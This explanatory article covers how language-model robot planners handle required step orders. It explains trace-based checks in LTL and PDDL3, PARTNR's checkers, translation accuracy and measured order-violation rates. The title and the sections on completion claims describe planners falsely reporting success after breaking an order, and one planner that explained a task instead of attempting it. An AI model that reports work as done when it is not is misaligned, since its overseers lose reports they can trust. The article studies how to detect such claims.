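# Ordering constraints in robot plans made by language models: broken sequences and false reports of success

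## How a language model plans for a robot, and what a required order adds

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can also plan for a robot. A person gives an instruction in ordinary words, the model works out the next step, and other software turns that step into movement. Many everyday instructions require a particular order as well as a result, such as "take the candles off the table before you bring the plates." An **ordering constraint** is a requirement that one thing become true, or one action happen, before another. A robot can achieve every result in the instruction and still break the constraint, and the model may then report success. Whether anyone notices the mistake depends on how the planning works and what evidence remains after the robot stops.

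### The planning loop

The **planner** is the language model that chooses the robot's next high-level step or writes the whole list of steps. It calls **skills**, which are ready-made robot actions such as pick, place, open or go to. Each skill involves a good deal of perception and motion control, and the planner does not drive the motors itself.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early form of the loop, a system named SayCan that ran on a mobile robot in a kitchen. Each skill had a label, such as "find a sponge". The language model gave the probability that a label was a sensible next step for the instruction, and a separately trained estimator gave the probability that the skill would work from the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplied the two, ran the skill with the highest product, added its label to the model's input, and repeated the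 process. It stopped when the label with the highest product was "done".

SayCan's language model received no feedback on whether a step had worked. Huang, Xia and colleagues pointed out in *Inner Monologue* (2022) that planners of that generation assumed each step had succeeded. They gave the model feedback as text: whether the last skill had succeeded, a list of the objects in view, and sometimes an answer from a person nearby.

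Current systems still work this way. One example is Pigey, which Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) tested on a real robot arm in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*. In Pigey, a general model that accepts images and text can call five tools: Perceive, Pick, DropAbove, VLARollout (which passes a short command to a trained motor policy) and Done. Suppose the instruction is to put a cup on a tray. The model calls Perceive and gets camera views and the names of the objects in them. It then calls Pick with the label "cup", and a grasp planner plans and carries out the motion. The model gets back a picture from the wrist camera, the position of the hand, the width of the gripper's opening and a flag for whether the fingers hold anything. It reads these, calls DropAbove with the label "tray", reads the next observation and calls Done.

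In Pigey, the software behind Pick and DropAbove receives only the short command, not the full instruction, so it has no information about the required order of steps. The robot follows the order in the user's sentence only if the planner issues the commands in that order.

A planner can work from a text description of the scene instead of a picture. In *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), which uses simulated household tasks, the planner reads a description of rooms, furniture and movable objects, with their states. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 model run an indoor robot from a snapshot of short statements, such as which object is on which table. Their prompt treated the snapshot as something that could become outdated once the robot moved or a person intervened. Google's commercial model Gemini Robotics ER 2 takes continuous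 video and can work out the next step while the current one is still under way, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026).

The planner itself usually ends the loop, sometimes without a special action. In Thea, a system from Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a reply that calls no tool ends the task, and the text of that reply reports the outcome. According to the same paper, ending is harder for a robot than for a model that writes software. A software command returns an exit code, a number that marks success or failure, but a gripper that has closed on air returns no such signal. Engineers therefore have to build the test themselves, and Thea runs one after every manipulation. In VIGIL, a benchmark from Chen, Fang and colleagues' *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the agent ends with a report that contains a status, such as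 "success" or "open", and a short summary. A program then compares the status with the true state of the simulation, which the agent cannot see.

A **completion claim** is the planner's statement, or "done" action, that the task is complete. It comes from the same model that chose the steps, so a planner that lost track of the order halfway through has no new source of information to recover it from at the end. How far to trust the claim is a separate question. Some systems add a separate check. In Pigey's procedure, Done ends the run, but the run counts as a success only if it also passes a separate test of the task. Lima and colleagues had another language model read the log and send the planner back to work where necessary. They built this check to catch a planner that explained a task instead of attempting it, which is a different fault from doing the steps in the wrong order.

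### Whole plans and robot programs

A planner can also write out every step before the robot moves. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, call this action sequencing. The model gets the starting state and the goal and returns a list of actions. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Robotouille*, a simulated kitchen. One prompt asked for the complete plan, and another showed the model the new state after each action.

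When order matters, a complete list is useful because a person or a program can check it before the robot moves. But a robot can still go wrong while following a correct list. Suppose the steps are to pick up the cup, place it on the tray, pick it up again, and place it on the table. If the first placement misses and the cup lands beside the tray, a robot that follows the list without checking the result will pick the cup up from there and set it on the table. The steps were in the required order, but the cup was never on the tray. A planner in a loop receives an observation after the miss and can try again.

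The other alternative is for the model to write code. For the command "move the coke can a bit to the right", a list of steps would be to pick up the can, move a bit right and put it down. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares this list with a short program, written by the model, that keeps moving the gripper towards the can until the can is in it, closes the gripper, reads its position, shifts one coordinate by a fixed amount and lets go. Loops and conditions, as well as the sequence of lines, now determine the order of events. That order can therefore depend on sensor readings, and a reader cannot always tell from the program which branch will run.

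All three methods are in use, often together. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) compares a program written in advance, which runs without the model, with an agent that calls the same tools one at a time. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation testbed in which an agent can alternate between direct commands and short programs within one attempt. While a program runs, the model is not called again until the program stops or reaches its step limit. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice to the agent. Its agents mostly commanded the robot directly when they had only sensor readings and the simulation waited for them, and wrote programs when they had the full simulator state or when the simulation did not wait. Anyone judging an ordered task therefore cannot count on having a list of steps to inspect, but every method can leave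 a record of what happened.

### The cup, the tray and the table

Take the instruction "put the cup on the tray before you put it on the table", with the cup starting on a shelf. "The cup is on the tray" and "the cup is on the table" are both **propositions**, statements about the world that are true or false at each moment. A **trace** records which propositions were true at each step of a run. Here are the traces of a correct run and of a run that skips the tray.

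| Moment | Correct run: on tray? | Correct run: on table? | Tray skipped: on tray? | Tray skipped: on table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | no | no |
| After the first placing | yes | no | no | yes |
| End | no | yes | no | yes |

As the last rows show, both runs end with the cup on the table and the tray empty. Both therefore pass a **final-state check**, which tests only the state of the world when the run ends. The second run is still an **order violation**, a run that breaks an ordering constraint, whatever its final state.

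A robot can also break the required order without skipping a step. It could put the cup on the table, move it onto the tray and then return it to the table. The cup has been in both places and ends up where it should, but it reached the table before the tray.

Checking the skills one by one doesn't help either, because in the run without the tray, both Pick and the placing worked. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) makes the general point that finishing a skill does not establish that the whole task is complete. It distinguishes goals that concern only the last state from ordered tasks, which may also restrict the states in between. Yang and colleagues likewise don't accept a completed tool call or the agent's own claim as proof of success. Their evaluator also checks what happened during the run when the task requires it.

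Final-state checks are common because many tasks require only a particular end state. If the instruction is to get the dirty plates into the sink, it doesn't matter how they get there. Such a check is not enough for a task like the cup example because, as Li and colleagues observe, a formula about the goal state leaves out the order of the subgoals. PARTNR has similar tasks. In one, the robot and its human partner must bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. The cups must be in the kitchen at some point but not at the end, so the scoring program treats "in the kitchen" as a temporary condition and tests it against the complete sequence of simulator states.

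In some ordered tasks, unlike the one with the cup, the end state shows whether the robot followed the required order. The burgers in *Robotouille* have different top and bottom buns, so a finished stack shows what went where. Li and colleagues give the example of a turkey that belongs on a plate before it goes on the table. If the robot leaves out the plate, the turkey sits directly on the table, and a photograph is enough to show the mistake.

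### Four kinds of order

Orders differ in where they come from, and this decides what happens when a planner gets one wrong.

**Physically forced order** is the easiest kind to handle. If a robot reaches into a drawer before opening it, the reach fails. In *Robotouille*, an action whose preconditions do not hold leaves the state unchanged, and the physical robot of Lima and colleagues returns a brief diagnosis, such as an unreachable pose. The planner learns of its mistake and can correct it. However, an agent can still attempt steps in the wrong order. One task in *Embodied First Exam* is to store a tomato in a fridge that starts out shut, so the robot has to open the door, put the tomato in and shut the door. No robot can get the tomato in while the door is shut, but an agent can drop it on the floor before it has opened the door.

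**Order stated by the user** holds only if the planner follows it or another program enforces it, because the environment doesn't block a step taken out of order. The cup and tray are one example. In another, from PARTNR, the robot must take the candles off the dining table before it brings the plates. If it puts the plates down first and removes the candles afterwards, every skill succeeds, no error message comes back, and the table ends up as the user wanted it.

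**Order that safety requires but the user does not mention** is harder still, because the user's request may suggest a different order. Lima and colleagues told their robot to "go to table 3 and take the box from there to table 2". The box held a multimeter. The robot's camera was on its arm, so looking at a table while holding the box would have tipped the multimeter out, and the robot was not allowed to put anything down on a surface it had not yet seen. The safe order was to visit table 2 first, look at it, and only then go to table 3 for the box. The robot did this, but the engineers had written the restriction into its standing instructions, along with the rule that the arm must retract before the base drives off.

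Breaking this kind of order does not always cause a failure. In a longer trial, the same robot put the box down on table 2 without looking again, and nothing went wrong because the table still had plenty of free space. With less room, the box might have struck something. A planner that breaks a safety order may therefore succeed many times, and when it does fail, it can cause damage without a harmless error message first.

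**Merely efficient order** saves time and effort but is not required by the task. A cook who starts the patty before cutting the lettuce finishes sooner than one who cuts the lettuce first, but both serve the same burger. The robot of Lima and colleagues sometimes located both the multimeter and the box before going back to pick up the multimeter, which added driving and looking but did not typically stop it from completing the task. A slow sequence breaks no requirement, so it should not be counted as an order violation. A benchmark's rules can still make it count as a failure. *Robotouille*, for example, cuts off any attempt that exceeds one and a half times the smallest possible number of steps, even if nothing in the task forbids the order used.

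## Writing an ordering constraint so that it can be checked

Before a program can score a run for order, someone must turn the instruction into a requirement on the trace. Engineers often write such requirements in **linear temporal logic** (LTL), a formal language with operators for words like "eventually" and "until". LTL traditionally assumes a trace that never ends (*Time to Reason*, 2026). A robot's run ends, so constraints on it need the finite-trace version of each operator.

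### Four operators and three formulas

Let a stand for "the cup is on the tray" and b for "the cup is on the table". The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, give the finite-trace meanings of F, G and U, and *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) gives that of W. Applied to the cup, they come to this:

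- F b, "eventually": b is true at some step, no later than the last one.
- G b, "always": b is true at every step up to and including the last.
- ¬b U a, strong "until": a is true at some step, and b is false at every step before it.
- ¬b W a, weak "until": either ¬b U a holds, or b is false at every step of the trace.

Strong until requires the cup to reach the tray, whereas weak until also allows the cup to stay off both the tray and the table for the whole run.

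Someone formalising "put the cup on the tray before you put it on the table" might plausibly write (¬b U a) ∧ F b, ¬b W a, or F(a ∧ F b). The last formula means that the cup is on the tray at some step and on the table at that step or a later one. The table gives the results of all three formulas and a final-state check for b on four runs that start with the cup on a shelf.

| Run | (¬b U a) ∧ F b | ¬b W a | F(a ∧ F b) | Final state: b |
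|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray, then table | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Table only | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Table, then tray, then table again | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Neither | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The final-state check again misses both runs that broke the order. F(a ∧ F b) catches the robot that skipped the tray, but it passes the robot that went to the table first and then redid the steps, because it requires only one correct pair somewhere in the trace and doesn't restrict what came earlier. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, makes the same point about a robot that must visit a kitchen and then a fridge. Adding the operator X ("at the next step") to get F(a ∧ X F b) forces a later visit to the second place but still allows an earlier one.

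F(a ∧ F b) is usually too weak to translate a sentence with "before" in it, but it is a likely mistake because it is natural to write. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a prompt as the example translation of a sentence in which one thing eventually holds "and after that" another does, and it is correct for that sentence.

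A robot that never moves satisfies ¬b W a. This is correct as a check on order, since the robot does nothing in the wrong sequence, but it doesn't show whether the task got done. Adding the goal F b fixes this by requiring the cup to be on the table at some step. The cup then can't stay off the table throughout, so a run can satisfy ¬b W a only by satisfying ¬b U a. Exactly the same runs therefore satisfy (¬b W a) ∧ F b and (¬b U a) ∧ F b, so the choice between weak and strong until makes no difference once the goal is included.

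The constraint and the goal are still worth writing as two separate tests, with weak until for the constraint. A robot whose battery dies at the shelf then fails the goal but passes the constraint, so the flat battery is not counted as an order violation. Strong until alone would fail both this robot and one that went straight to the table, without distinguishing between them.

F b is also true of a run in which the robot moves the cup from the tray to the table and then back. If the cup has to be on the table when the robot stops, the goal should be F G b, "from some step onwards, always b". On a finite trace, this is the same as checking b in the final state. The full requirement for the cup is therefore (¬b W a) ∧ F G b, where the first part adds a condition on the steps before the final state.

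### What the sentence leaves open

The instruction about the cup leaves open some points that the formula must settle, such as whether redoing the steps repairs a violation. It does under F(a ∧ F b), but never under either kind of until. The right choice depends on what the tray is for. If it is there to catch drips, a wet cup has already marked the table, and redoing the steps won't remove the mark. If a person fills the cup while it stands on the tray, redoing the steps delivers a full cup, and the user may be satisfied.

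*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), a catalogue of common robot tasks, has separate names for these cases. A "sequenced visit" allows the robot to go to the later place first, an "ordered visit" forbids this, and a "strict ordered visit" also forbids going to the earlier place more than once before the later one. The wording of the command can signal which the user means. In the sample commands of *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), "followed by" marks a sequenced visit and "but not until" marks an ordered one, while the strict version needs a phrase as explicit as "in that exact order without repetitions". Few household instructions need the strict version, under which a robot would fail if it set the cup on the tray, lifted it to improve its grip and set it down again.

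The same work extends the ordered visit to any number of places, with one until operator for each consecutive pair. For three places, the formula is (¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ (¬p₃ U p₂) ∧ F p₃. It needs no separate clause for p₁ and p₃, because p₃ cannot come before p₂, and p₂ cannot come before p₁.

The until formulas don't work when the later result is already true at the start. One PARTNR instruction is to move a cup from the table to the sink and then return it to the table. Here b, "the cup is on the table", is true at the first step, so a formula that keeps b false until the cup reaches the sink fails before the robot has moved. F(a ∧ F b) works for this task, where a now means "the cup is in the sink". Another solution is to make b an event instead of a state, such as "the robot sets the cup down on the table", which is false at the start. According to Quartey, a proposition can be either a state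 or an event linked to a skill, as long as its author specifies which.

Another choice is whether both propositions may become true at the same step. Suppose the tray stands on the table, and "on the table" is defined loosely enough to include a cup on the tray. Then a and b become true together. The formula ¬b U a allows this, because it requires b to be false only at the steps before a becomes true. The robot can therefore put the cup on the tray, leave it there and pass every test. Writing ¬b U (a ∧ ¬b) forbids the tie, but under the loose definition every robot that uses the tray then fails, including one that does the task properly. The solution here is to redefine b as "the cup touches the table top", which makes all the formulas work again.

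Definitions of spatial relations affect scores more than one might expect. In PARTNR, Chang and colleagues count an object as on top of another if a ray pointing straight down from a corner of the first object's bounding box hits the second. Read literally, this also covers a cup that the gripper is carrying above the table on its way to the tray. If the cup must be on the tray (a) before it is on the table (b), the software would wrongly record b before a unless it limits the length of the ray or waits for the gripper to let go.

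If there are several cups, the user may or may not care whether the same one goes to both places. If a means "some cup is on the tray" and b means "some cup is on the table", a robot can pass the check by putting one cup on the tray and taking another straight from the shelf to the table. To track individual cups, the formula needs separate propositions for each one. With two cups, the formula ((¬b₁ U a₁) ∧ F b₁) ∨ ((¬b₂ U a₂) ∧ F b₂), where ∨ means "or", requires at least one cup to make the full trip and doesn't constrain the other. If no cup may reach the table without passing over the tray, the formula is (¬b₁ W a₁) ∧ (¬b₂ W a₂). This rule needs weak until (W) because some cups may never leave the shelf.

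Finally, the first result has to last in some tasks but not in others. The cup must leave the tray to reach the table, so requiring a to hold at the end would make the task impossible. But when the robot puts toys in a box before it arranges plants on a shelf, the user presumably wants the toys to stay in the box. F G a requires them to be there when the run ends. G(a → G a), where the arrow means "if … then", is stricter and requires that they never leave the box once they are in it. A robot that takes a toy out to make room and puts it back passes F G a but fails the stricter formula.

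### The "sometime-before" constraint in PDDL3

An author who does not want to write temporal logic can use a ready-made constraint. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard input language for automated planning programs, and Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe a version of it with constraints on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. For the cup, one would write:

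(sometime-before (on cup table) (on cup tray))

The later event comes first in the brackets, so the order is easy to get backwards. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, specify that every state in which the first proposition is true must come after a state in which the second is true. A plan therefore violates the constraint if both propositions first become true in the same state. A plan in which the cup never reaches the table satisfies it. In LTL, sometime-before is ¬b W (a ∧ ¬b), because the tray condition, a, must hold in some state before the cup is first on the table, and b is still false in that state.

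No later step can repair a broken sometime-before constraint. Bonassi and colleagues group sometime-before constraints with those that a program can check on any opening part of a plan. The program only has to track whether the cup has been on the tray yet. If the cup starts on the table, their method reports that the problem has no solution.

That single remembered fact also limits what the constraint can express. Lima and colleagues' robot had a rule that its arm must retract before the base drives off. If the rule were written as sometime-before, with driving as the later event, the first retraction would satisfy it permanently, and the robot could make every later trip with its arm out. The word "before" can also describe a rule that applies every time, but such a rule needs a different form, such as G(driving → retracted).

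Gerevini and Long limited their constraints to states, though they saw value in constraints on actions too. They also separated hard constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy, from preferences, which can each carry a penalty if the plan violates them. An order that the user stated belongs among the hard constraints, while one that only saves time is a preference. Rules that must hold for every task, such as operating procedures, can go in the file that describes the robot's domain, so that nobody has to repeat them for each problem.

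### PARTNR's graph of propositions

PARTNR's checkers use a TemporalConstraint, a directed acyclic graph whose arrows connect propositions and never form a loop. An arrow from proposition 0 to proposition 1 means that 0 must become true at an earlier time step than 1. The checker marks a run unsuccessful if the run satisfies the propositions out of order. One task is to put two toys in the toy box and then set two plants next to each other on a shelf. This gives two propositions about toys and three about plants, and the graph has six arrows, one from each toy proposition to each plant proposition. The toys can go in either order, and so can the plants.

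Other parts of the checker settle what the instruction left open. A SameArgConstraint requires the same cup to satisfy several propositions. A TerminalSatisfactionConstraint lists the propositions that must hold at the last step. The form that Chang and colleagues gave their human annotators assumed that every proposition must hold at the last step unless the annotator listed it as an exception. If a cup only passes through the kitchen, forgetting to list its time there as an exception makes the task impossible.

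A checker can also use the relation "after_satisfied", which delays the test of one proposition until another has come true. Chang and colleagues use it for a ball and a bat that must go to the kitchen and then to the closet, because they might already be in the closet at the start. Because of the delay, the checker would also pass a robot that put them in the closet too early and then redid the steps. "After_satisfied" thus behaves like F(a ∧ F b), while TemporalConstraint behaves like an until formula that forbids ties. Someone who adapts a PARTNR checker should know which of the two it uses.

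Chang and colleagues could not write every checker for 100,000 tasks by hand, so a language model, CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, wrote them in three passes. It listed the propositions, sorted them into groups such that each group must be complete before the next, and then added the constraints on which objects must be the same or different. Sorting into groups is easier for a model than drawing a graph, and they found it expressive enough for their tasks. But groups cannot describe two independent orders, which need a graph with two separate arrows. Suppose that the cup must go to the tray before the table, and that the candles must come off the dining table before the plates arrive. If the first steps of both orders form one group and the second steps form the next, a robot that finishes with the cup before it touches the candles is wrongly marked as failing.

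The model's unaided checkers were accurate about 50% of the time. To improve them, the team first had people correct the checkers for 1,000 instructions. A language model had produced each remaining instruction by adapting one of those 1,000 to a different house, so the team could put the original instruction's verified checker in the prompt. Manual inspection then found 92% of the checkers accurate. The retrieved example was almost a template, since it already had the right order and mostly just the objects and rooms had to change. A person with an entirely new instruction has no such template, so the 50% figure is probably a better estimate of how accurate that model, now an old one, would have been.

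Ordering errors were among the most common errors that remained. In a sample of 100 tasks of each type, 3% of the checkers for ordered tasks and 7% of those for spatial arrangement tasks put propositions in the wrong temporal group. In one example, the robot must return the plates to the kitchen before tidying the living room, but the faulty checker accepts either order. Such errors are hard to notice because the checker records a task done in the wrong order as a success. People therefore reviewed every task in the validation and test sets, so most of the remaining faulty checkers are in the training data.

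### Translating ordinary sentences into formulas

How accurately a language model translates a sentence into LTL depends heavily on the sentence. Bayat and colleagues randomly generated 897 distinct formulas, added equivalent rewritings of many of them, turned them all into English, and had models translate the English back. A translation counted as correct if it was true of exactly the same traces as the original formula. With instructions but no examples, Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.7% right and GPT-5.5 got 62.8%. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and as their temporal operators were nested more deeply. The length of the English sentence mattered much less.

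Models should do better than these averages on a single everyday two-step order, because its formula, (¬b U a) ∧ F b, has seven symbols and operators, while the largest in the benchmark have 80. Some of the failures came from the wording of the English paraphrases. The team inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

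Connecting the formula to a particular place makes the task harder. When Bayat and colleagues replaced the abstract propositions with coloured regions that a robot could drive to, and reworded the sentences as instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was 48.4%. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, had already found that existing systems handled the logic with high accuracy but struggled to match the propositions to a scene. Correct syntax is also weak evidence that a formula has the right meaning. On sentences set in a context, the specialised system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced formulas with correct syntax 93.7% of the time, but with the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. Three general models from 2024 scored between 7% and 15% on the same test.

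Asking the model to translate a sentence again helps with slips but does much less when the model misreads the sentence. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six models each translated 15 requirements five times. Averaged over the models, first-attempt success ranged from 100% on two requirements to 17% on the hardest. Four of the six models failed all five attempts at the hardest requirement.

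Many sentences are hard to formalize because they are ambiguous. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that the most common failure on requirements from the aerospace industry involved sentences that did not state when something should happen. Models then tended to write only "eventually". For an ordered task, this can remove the order, since F a ∧ F b still holds if the robot visits the table before the tray. No prompt can fully fix this, because the sentence does not contain the timing information.

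Other sentences contain a time word that could apply to more than one part of the sentence. In "wipe the tray and put the cup on it before you bring the plates", it is unclear whether the wiping must also come before the plates. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which uses a relative of LTL for continuous signals, tested whether ChatGPT could list all the valid readings of five ambiguous sentences. It could not do so reliably, and its main error was attaching the timing to the wrong part. The paper cautions that this result depends on the prompt, but a system that returns only one formula hides the ambiguity.

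People who check the model's work make mistakes too. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students who had taken a logic course and researchers who knew LTL. When translating English into formulas, students in the two later classes got 47% wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable readings of an unclear sentence. For example, "Blue will turn on" was meant to cover a light that is already on, but some students required the light to be off first. The same question arises when the cup starts on the table. In the later finite-trace study, Greenman and colleagues recruited participants through a research symposium on that logic, and about a third of the formulas those participants wrote were wrong.

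One of the students' most common mistakes in reading formulas was mistaking strong until for weak until. Half of one class and nine of the eleven students in another did so at least once. This mistake can also affect a safeguard in Bayat and colleagues' system, which translates the generated formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to approve it. The rule for U produces "… holds until … holds". A user who reads "the cup is not on the table until the cup is on the tray" can easily approve it without noticing that the formula also requires the cup to reach the tray.

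Example runs avoid this problem because the user doesn't have to interpret the word "until". English and Walker's benchmark includes sample traces for testing formulas, and the four runs of the cup can be used to test the formula for a single instruction. The person who gave the instruction decides which runs are acceptable, and a program checks whether the formula accepts the same ones. If that person would accept a run in which the robot puts the cup on the table, moves it to the tray and puts it back, then (¬b U a) ∧ F b is too strict for what they want, even if it translates the sentence well.

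## How often planners break a required order

Very few studies count order violations separately. Most report one success rate for ordered tasks, which combines order errors with all other failures. The closest recent figure to a violation rate is from *ViTL* (Liang, Dai and Vasile, 2026), where GPT-5.2 failed 11.7% of navigation commands with complicated ordering rules, including runs that failed for other reasons.

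### How to read a rate

A planner that ignores the required order still gets it right some of the time. If a robot does every step exactly once in a random order, it satisfies a constraint between two steps half the time. If all k steps must follow a fixed sequence, only one of the k! possible orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1) is correct. Many tasks constrain only some pairs of steps, and for these the chance of success is the number of allowed orders divided by k!.

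| Required order | Allowed orders | Success by luck |
|---|---|---|
| One step before another | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Two separate pairs, each in order | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Two toys put away before two plants are placed | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Chain of three steps | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Chain of four steps | 1 of 24 | 4% |
| Chain of five steps | 1 of 120 | 0.8% |

Satisfying a single "before" constraint is weak evidence that a planner took the order into account. A planner that breaks such a constraint in 10% of runs may have ignored the order in 20% of them and got it right by chance in half of those. Getting a chain of four or five steps in the right order by chance is much less likely.

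Real planners don't choose at random, so a more realistic baseline is a planner that follows the order in which the sentence mentions the steps. This planner always gets "Put the cup on the tray before you put it on the table" right, because the tray comes first in the sentence, but it always gets "Before you put the cup on the table, put it on the tray" wrong. If a test set uses only the first wording, its results can't show whether a planner understands "before" or just follows the order of mention.

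The order-violation rate also depends on which runs are counted. If a robot drops the cup before putting it anywhere in 50 of 100 runs, and puts it on the table too early in 10 of the other 50, the rate is 10% of all runs but 20% of the runs in which the robot got far enough to break the order. A clumsier robot would have a lower rate on the first measure because fewer of its runs would get that far.

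It also matters whether a study tests the planner alone or the robot as well. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, criticizes many benchmarks for testing one or the other without stating which. The best way to isolate the effect of an ordering constraint would be to run the same task with and without it. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) creates planning problems in roughly this way, by adding temporal constraints to existing environments.

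### Results from 2024

PARTNR compares ordered tasks with unordered ones, but the two groups contain different tasks. Chang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a model now more than two years old, to plan household tasks in simulation. They report that success was 27% lower, in relative terms, on temporal tasks, which have a required order, than on tasks with no constraints. When separate models controlled the robot and its simulated human partner, success fell from 82% to 60%, or 22 percentage points.

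| Who plans | No constraints | Required order | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for each of two agents | 82% | 60% | 22 | 27% |
| One model for both agents | 84% | 59% | 25 | 30% |
| One agent working alone | 85% | 58% | 27 | 32% |

The standard errors are two to three points, so the gap is too large to be noise. Coordination with a partner can't explain it, because the agent working alone had the largest drop. Constraints in general don't seem to be the problem either, since success on tasks with spatial constraints, such as placing two books next to each other, was between 81% and 85%.

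Still, the 22 points don't measure how often planners broke a required order. Chang and colleagues list three ways planners lost track of a task (leaving out steps, doing them in the wrong order, and undoing completed steps) but don't count them separately. An ordered task can also have other constraints, such as a step that only the human can do, and some tasks require the planner to move the same object more than once.

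If the ordered tasks were as easy as the others apart from the order, the planner kept the order in roughly 73% (60/82) of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. That is somewhat better than the 50% expected from ordering a single pair at random. The ordered tasks were probably harder in other ways too, in which case the planner kept the order more often than this estimate suggests.

People solved 93% of PARTNR's tasks across all task types. They could make up to three attempts at a task they failed, and the software told them what had gone wrong, including any steps done in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues kept the best attempt, so the 93% figure doesn't show how often people break a required order on their first attempt.

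Li and colleagues counted wrong-order errors separately in *Embodied Agent Interface*. They had models write complete action lists and ran each list in a symbolic simulator, stopping if an action was impossible. On 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, a set of long household activities, wrong-order errors stopped 15% of the plans by Llama 3 70B, 9% of those by GPT-4o, 5% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none of those by o1-preview. On the shorter tasks of VirtualHome, another household simulator, the rates ranged from 0% to 2%. Missing steps were much more common, stopping 36% of GPT-4o's plans and 6% of o1-preview's on BEHAVIOR.

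These figures count only errors in physically forced order. They would not count putting the plates on the table before removing the candles as an error. Each failed plan is also generally counted under only one error, so the figures leave out any later order errors in the same plan.

Li and colleagues' test of whether a plan reached its goal would also miss some order violations. Their goals can contain "then", which works much like F(a ∧ F b), meaning that a happens at some point and b happens at the same time or later. A robot that does b too early can therefore still pass if it redoes the steps in the right order. Li and colleagues had not implemented "until", which could be used to forbid b before a.

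Researchers also differ on whether to call an error a missing step or a wrong order. Li and colleagues count an attempt to take something out of a closed box as a missing step if the plan has no step for opening it. But Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*, call a very similar mistake an ordering violation. In their example, a person asks the robot to take the cola from the table and pass it to them. The plan has the robot go to the table, find the cola, grasp it and pass it without going back to the person, so the robot would let go of the cola at the table.

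Both labels are reasonable, because the plan lacks a step and also breaks the constraint that the robot must return before it hands anything over. A robot that skips the tray breaks the constraint on the cup in the same way. Anyone comparing wrong-order rates from two studies should therefore check how each one classifies a skipped first step.

Sim and colleagues tested language models on 100 commands of the kind used in a competition for household service robots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote acceptable plans for 81% of the commands with one long prompt, and for 88% with a shorter prompt that covered only the relevant type of task. Two small models that ran on a laptop scored 7% and 17% with the long prompt, and 33% and 54% with the shorter ones. The shorter prompts relied on a correct label for the type of task, so a robot that has to work out the label itself may do less well.

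Broken ordering constraints were one of three common failures with the long prompt, along with missing arguments and plans that turned into ordinary prose. Sim and colleagues don't say how often each occurred. A manual review found that Claude's successful plans from the long prompt often left out required intermediate steps, so the 81% may be somewhat too high.

### The ViTL experiment

ViTL tests order more directly, and with a newer model. Liang and colleagues generated 2,000 navigation commands from templates that combined "then", "or" and "do not … until …", and filled them with household objects such as a chair, a bed or a TV. Each command named up to six targets and came with a correct LTL formula. Every action was reduced to reaching an object, so "turn on the TV" meant going to the TV.

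The experiment modeled the robot's movements only as probabilities. The robot always reached a chosen target it had already seen. If it hadn't seen the target, it had a fixed chance of finding it. Otherwise, it came across a different object, and the system chose a target again. Liang and colleagues repeated the test with this chance set at values from 10% to 100%. The experiment included no dropped objects or blocked doors that could have affected the results.

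They compared two ways of using GPT-5.2. In the first, the model was the planner. At each decision it received the command, the objects seen so far, an ordered list of those already reached, and any that had proved unreachable. In the prompt, they told it to follow the order implied by the task and finish as fast as possible, and allowed it to revisit objects. Its output was the next target or "DONE".

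In the second, GPT-5.2's only task was to translate the command into LTL once, before the robot set off. Software then turned the formula into an **automaton**, a small state machine that tracks how much of the requirement the run has met. For example, the command "Clean either the chair or the couch, then turn on the tv" becomes F((chair ∨ couch) ∧ F tv). The automaton's starting state has two useful exits, one for the chair and one for the couch. Both lead to a second state, and the TV leads from there to the final, accepting state.

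ViTL chooses targets by finding the path through the automaton to the accepting state with the lowest total penalty. An object the robot has already seen carries a small penalty, an unseen object a larger one, and an object it has failed to reach a much larger one. If the robot is looking for a chair and spots a couch, the path through the couch now has the lower penalty, so the robot goes to the couch instead. The automaton's state changes only when the robot reaches a target, not when it drives past one.

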